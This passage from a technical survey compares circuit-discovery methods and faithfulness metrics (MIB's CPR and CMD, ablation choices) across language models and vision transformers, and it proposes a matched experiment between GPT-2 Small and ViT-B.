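Each circuit comes within three percentage points of the full model's accuracy on its own kind of prompt, but gives a different answer from the model on 9% to 10% of the prompts. The accuracy gap is smaller because some of the changed answers are corrections. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the task is much easier than picking one of 1,000 image classes.

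### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is the standard comparison of circuit search methods for language models. It covers name completion, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, in four models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B. Each prompt has a fixed corrupted version, so the benchmark tests every method on the same contrast between the two.

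MIB tests a method's circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. At each size k it calculates the usual faithfulness ratio f from logit differences, then summarises the curve in two ways:

$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk\qquad\quad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher when circuits favour the right answer more strongly. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is zero when circuits of every size match the full model. A random ordering of edges gets a CMD of about 0.75, the same as a method would get if its circuits recovered none of the full model's performance with half the edges.

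*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition that produced the best scores of 2025. On name completion in GPT-2 Small, the lowest CMD was 0.02, slightly better than EAP's 0.03. One of the methods that scored 0.02 discards edges whose estimated effect changes sign between samples of prompts. The highest CPR was 2.43, from a method that averages the scores of four others.

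A CPR of 2.43 means that the circuits' average preference for the right name is 2.43 times as strong as the full model's. Those circuits must have a CMD of at least 1.43, but the same method has a reported CMD of 0.03, so the two scores must come from different circuits. This is presumably because the CPR circuits keep only helpful edges and the CMD circuits also keep harmful ones.

The leading entry in 2026 is Matryoshka Attribution, which learns a single ordering of components by training on circuits of random sizes. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, report an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. If this score is CPR, which they call the benchmark's main measure, the same circuits would have an average CMD of at least 4.6, much worse than that of a random ordering. The method is very good at finding components that favour the right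 answer, but the circuits it finds don't reproduce the model's behaviour.

Arora and colleagues themselves point out that CPR lets very high scores at some circuit sizes make up for poor ones at others. They also object that CPR weights small and large circuits by the range of sizes they cover, so the large ones dominate. CMD has the same weighting problem. A CMD of 0.02 guarantees that a circuit with 20% of the edges comes within about 10% of the full model's logit difference, but a circuit with 2% of the edges could still recover nothing.

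In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) present JuntaLearner, which searches for sets of components that do the most damage when corrupted together. It beat Matryoshka Attribution's released circuits on CMD. However, *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD can penalize a method for correctly identifying components that work against the right answer, because including them lowers the circuit's performance.

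### The results side by side

Arrows in the table point from the full model's score to the circuit's, except in the row for Rajaram and colleagues, who removed their circuit.

| Study and model | Unit | Behaviour | Share kept | Faithfulness measure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conmy and colleagues, GPT-2 Small | Edge | Completing a span of years | 0.2% | None; overlap with hand-traced edges | 68 of 68 |
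| Bhaskar and colleagues, GPT-2 Small | Edge | Name completion | 3.4% | KL divergence (0 is best) | 0.25 |
| Bhaskar and colleagues, CodeLlama-13B | Edge | True-or-false expressions | 0.03% | Accuracy | 82% → 79% |
| Arad and colleagues, GPT-2 Small | Edge | Name completion | All sizes | CMD (0 is best) | 0.02 |
| Żukowska and colleagues, ViT-B | Edge in the reduced graph | Recognising one class | Under 10% | Accuracy on that class | 100% → nearly 100% |
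| Hamblin and colleagues, AlexNet trained to have weak kernels | Kernel | One channel's response | 50% | Correlation | Above 0.99 |
| Andrade and colleagues (2026), AlexNet | Connection | Recognising one class | 6% | Accuracy | 2% above the full network |
| Anani and colleagues, ResNet-101 | Channel | Recognising one class | 34% | Accuracy on that class | 78% → 95% |
| *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, ViT | Learned feature | Labelling one photograph | All sizes | Area under the faithfulness curve | 94.1% |
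| Ding and colleagues, OpenCLIP | Learned feature | Recognising an icon | 0.03% | Target logit of the circuit alone | Similar to a random circuit |
| Rajaram and colleagues, CLIP | Channel | Reading misleading text | 6% of one stage's edges, removed | Accuracy under attack after removal | 3% → 87% |

The residual replacement model has the visual score most similar to MIB's. Its area of 94.1% is 0.06 short of 1, and the areas for DINOv2 and CLIP are 0.15 and 0.18 short. The best CMD scores for MIB's combinations of models and tasks range from 0.00 to 0.18, so visual circuits look about as good as language circuits on this measure. However, the visual study capped faithfulness at 1, which hides any values above 1, and it found a separate circuit for each photograph, which is easier than finding one circuit for a whole class.

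### Why the percentages mislead

Ten percent of ViT-B's reduced graph is about 204 edges, while 0.03% of CodeLlama-13B's graph is 1,041, so the language circuit has about five times as many edges. The number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so the same number of edges is a much smaller share of a large network's graph.

Merging the attention inputs can also make the visual share larger. If the model needs only one of the 36 connections behind each shared edge, the 204 edges would be 0.6% of the full graph, well within Hanna and colleagues' target. If it needs all 36, and the circuit has the same mix of edges as the whole graph, the share stays at 10%. Nobody has tested which case is closer to the truth.

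Language-model circuits can also be recounted with shared attention inputs. CodeLlama-13B has 40 layers of 40 heads, so it would then have about 67,000 edges, and its instruction circuit would contain at most 1.5% of them. This shrinks the gap between CodeLlama-13B and ViT-B from a factor of several hundred to about six. GPT-2 Small is a fairer comparison because it has the same shape as ViT-B. Its name-completion circuit has about 390 edges, or 1.2% of the full graph, which could be up to 19% of the graph with shared inputs. By that count, the visual circuits may be no larger than the language ones.

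The name-completion prompts are also much less varied than photographs of zebras. They come from 30 sentence templates, and the right answer is always one of two names, while the photographs vary in pose, distance, lighting and background.

MIB offers some evidence that broader behaviours need larger circuits. In Llama-3.1, the best CMD is 0.01 for name completion, 0.09 for simple questions about the colours of objects, and 0.18 for the harder science questions. For comparison, a method would score about 0.15 if its circuits recovered none of the model's behaviour with 10% of the edges and all of it with 20%. The science questions are harder and more varied, so breadth may not be the only reason for the increase. Still, language models don't always have tiny circuits, and the best-known examples of such circuits come from unusually narrow tasks.

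### What each score rewards

Suppose a network chooses only between "zebra" and "horse", and "zebra" wins by 5 points on a photograph. Ablating everything reduces the margin to zero. One circuit reduces the margin to 1 and another raises it to 13.

| | Margin | Answer | Share of logit difference recovered | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 5 | Zebra | 100% | 0 |
| Weak circuit | 1 | Zebra | 20% | 0.28 |
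| Exaggerated circuit | 13 | Zebra | 260% | 0.05 |

Accuracy doesn't distinguish the two circuits. The exaggerated circuit does better on CPR, but the weak one does better on CMD because its margin is closer to 5. The exaggerated circuit does better on KL divergence because the full model was already almost certain of its answer. If each circuit multiplied every photograph's margin by a constant, both would correlate perfectly with the full model.

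The near-perfect accuracy of Vi-CD's circuits is therefore compatible with either kind of circuit. The closest measure for language-model circuits is Arora and colleagues' measure of compactness. It counts how often the circuit scores the right answer above the corrupted prompt's answer, and averages over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale to give small circuits more weight. Żukowska and colleagues could report the same measure for images, using the strongest rival class in place of the corrupted prompt's answer.

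### Language scores shift with the ablation

The language results also depend on how the circuits are tested. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested three hand-traced circuits with small changes in method. The original test of the name-completion circuit gave a score of 87%. It ablated whole heads outside the circuit by replacing their outputs with averages.

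When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of heads, which fits the circuit's definition better, the median score rose to well over 100%. Scores fell when they used values from individual corrupted prompts instead of averages, and when they ablated every word position instead of only those outside the circuit. The score also depended on how many prompts went into the averages. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging the percentages gave a much higher score than dividing one average by the other.

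Scores for individual prompts varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. These scores are ratios, which can become this large when the full model barely prefers one answer. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem in a task where the fully ablated model scored almost as well as the full model, so resampling the test prompts could shift a circuit's faithfulness by about 122 percentage points. The same could happen with images if a picture still gets a high "zebra" score after the zebra is replaced with inpainted savannah.

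Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation helps define the task. Their clearest example is a tiny compiled transformer that calculates the proportion of letters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Replacing the edge's value with one from another input changes nothing, but setting it to zero breaks the calculation, so whether the edge belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation used.

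ACDC did poorly on this model because Conmy and colleagues compared its results with a circuit defined by zero ablation, but ran the search by replacing activations with values from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation for both and made every method search over edges, all three methods they tested recovered the circuit perfectly.

Later work also suggests that circuit results depend on the ablation method. In MIB, EAP's circuit-model distance (CMD, where lower is better) on GPT-2 Small's name-completion task is 0.03 when the search replaces activations with corrupted values and 0.29 when it replaces them with averages, though the final test is the same. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found that ablation with averages gives much more complete circuits than activation patching. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*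 (2026) measures how much the reported effect of a fixed set of heads changes with the ablation, instead of assuming that one circuit is correct under all of them. The software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports several measures separately because they may disagree.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) adds that most studies keep all the outgoing connections of the selected components when they test a circuit. This can make the circuit look better than it is, because connections that the search didn't select can contribute to the result. Vi-CD's test is stricter because it keeps only the selected connections.

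The visual studies differ in their ablation methods at least as much as the language studies do. Their replacements include inpainted scenes, zeros, medians and noise. These choices probably explain some of the differences between their results.

### Why the ranking of methods reversed

Syed and colleagues found that EAP beat ACDC on average in language models, but Vi-CD, which works like ACDC, beat EAP by a wide margin in vision transformers. The two comparisons used different tests and different models.

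Changing the test alone can reverse the ranking of ACDC and EAP. EAP ranked higher when Syed and colleagues measured overlap with hand-traced circuits. Bhaskar and colleagues instead ran the circuits alone, as Żukowska and colleagues did, and ACDC beat EAP on GPT-2 Small's name-completion task. Giving EAP more data didn't help, and its divergence from the full model was 3.47 with 200 examples and 3.78 with 100,000.

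Miller and colleagues' results are another reason to discount overlap with hand-traced circuits as a test, because a search that uses one ablation may miss a circuit traced with another. But the ranking of search methods varies even when researchers test the circuits by running them. On the date task, Bhaskar and colleagues found that EAP performed better than ACDC at the smallest circuit sizes.

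Running the circuits alone doesn't explain why EAP did little better than random deletion in ViT-B, because MIB also runs them alone and EAP does well there. Its CMD, where lower is better, is between 0.01 and 0.18 on all 11 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.68 to 0.75 for random orderings. Its score of 0.03 on GPT-2 Small means that a circuit with 20% of the edges must come within about 15% of the full model's logit difference. EAP's scores are clearly informative in language models, and something in the vision experiment removes most of that information.

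That could be the images or a feature of the experiment, such as the reduced graph or the rule for turning scores into a circuit.

Scoring edges one at a time may also be a weakness in both kinds of model. On MIB, circuits built from exact patching effects had a CMD of 0.02 on name completion in GPT-2 Small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, where EAP scored 0.15. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they used fewer examples for the slow exact method, and because an edge's effect on its own may not predict its effect alongside others.

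In the name-completion circuit, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that corrupting the main heads, which normally copy the name, has an effect of only 0.14 because backup heads take over. Corrupting the backups has an effect of 0.74. When the team averaged over tests that held some later components fixed, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

### A matched experiment

The useful experiment that needs the least compute would be to run EAP on GPT-2 Small with shared attention inputs. If the resulting circuits were almost as bad as random ones, this reduced graph would explain much of EAP's failure in ViT-B. Running EAP on ViT-B's full graph would test the same explanation, which predicts that its circuits would improve. Neither experiment needs the slow edge-by-edge search.

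A full comparison would use GPT-2 Small and ViT-B, whose full graphs both have 32,491 edges. Researchers would run an ACDC-style search, EAP, EAP-IG, Edge Pruning and a random ordering on both models, with the same search criterion, number of examples and rule for building circuits. They would take all ablation values from matched corrupted inputs and test the circuits on new examples.

The comparison would need a narrow behaviour and a broad one for each model. For GPT-2 Small, these could be completing names in sentences built from one template and choosing the right verb form in varied natural sentences. For ViT-B, they could be recognising zebras in one pose on a plain background and recognising them in ordinary photographs. At the 1,000 images per second assumed earlier, the edge-by-edge search would take about two days for both visual behaviours at 20 thresholds each.

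The results should include the number of edges in each circuit as well as their share of the total, with sizes spaced logarithmically so that small circuits get enough weight. Uncapped logit recovery would show when a circuit exaggerates the logit, and accuracy on other classes would show false alarms. Researchers could also use two removal tests from Vaidyanathan and colleagues. "Kill" measures how much of the behaviour disappears when the circuit is corrupted, and "net" subtracts from this the average damage to other tasks, or to other classes for ViT-B.

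If ViT-B and GPT-2 Small had equally small circuits for narrow behaviours and larger ones for broad behaviours, the breadth of natural photographs would explain the difference between the published results. If ViT-B needed several times as many edges as GPT-2 Small for both kinds of behaviour, that would be good evidence that visual circuits are less compact.
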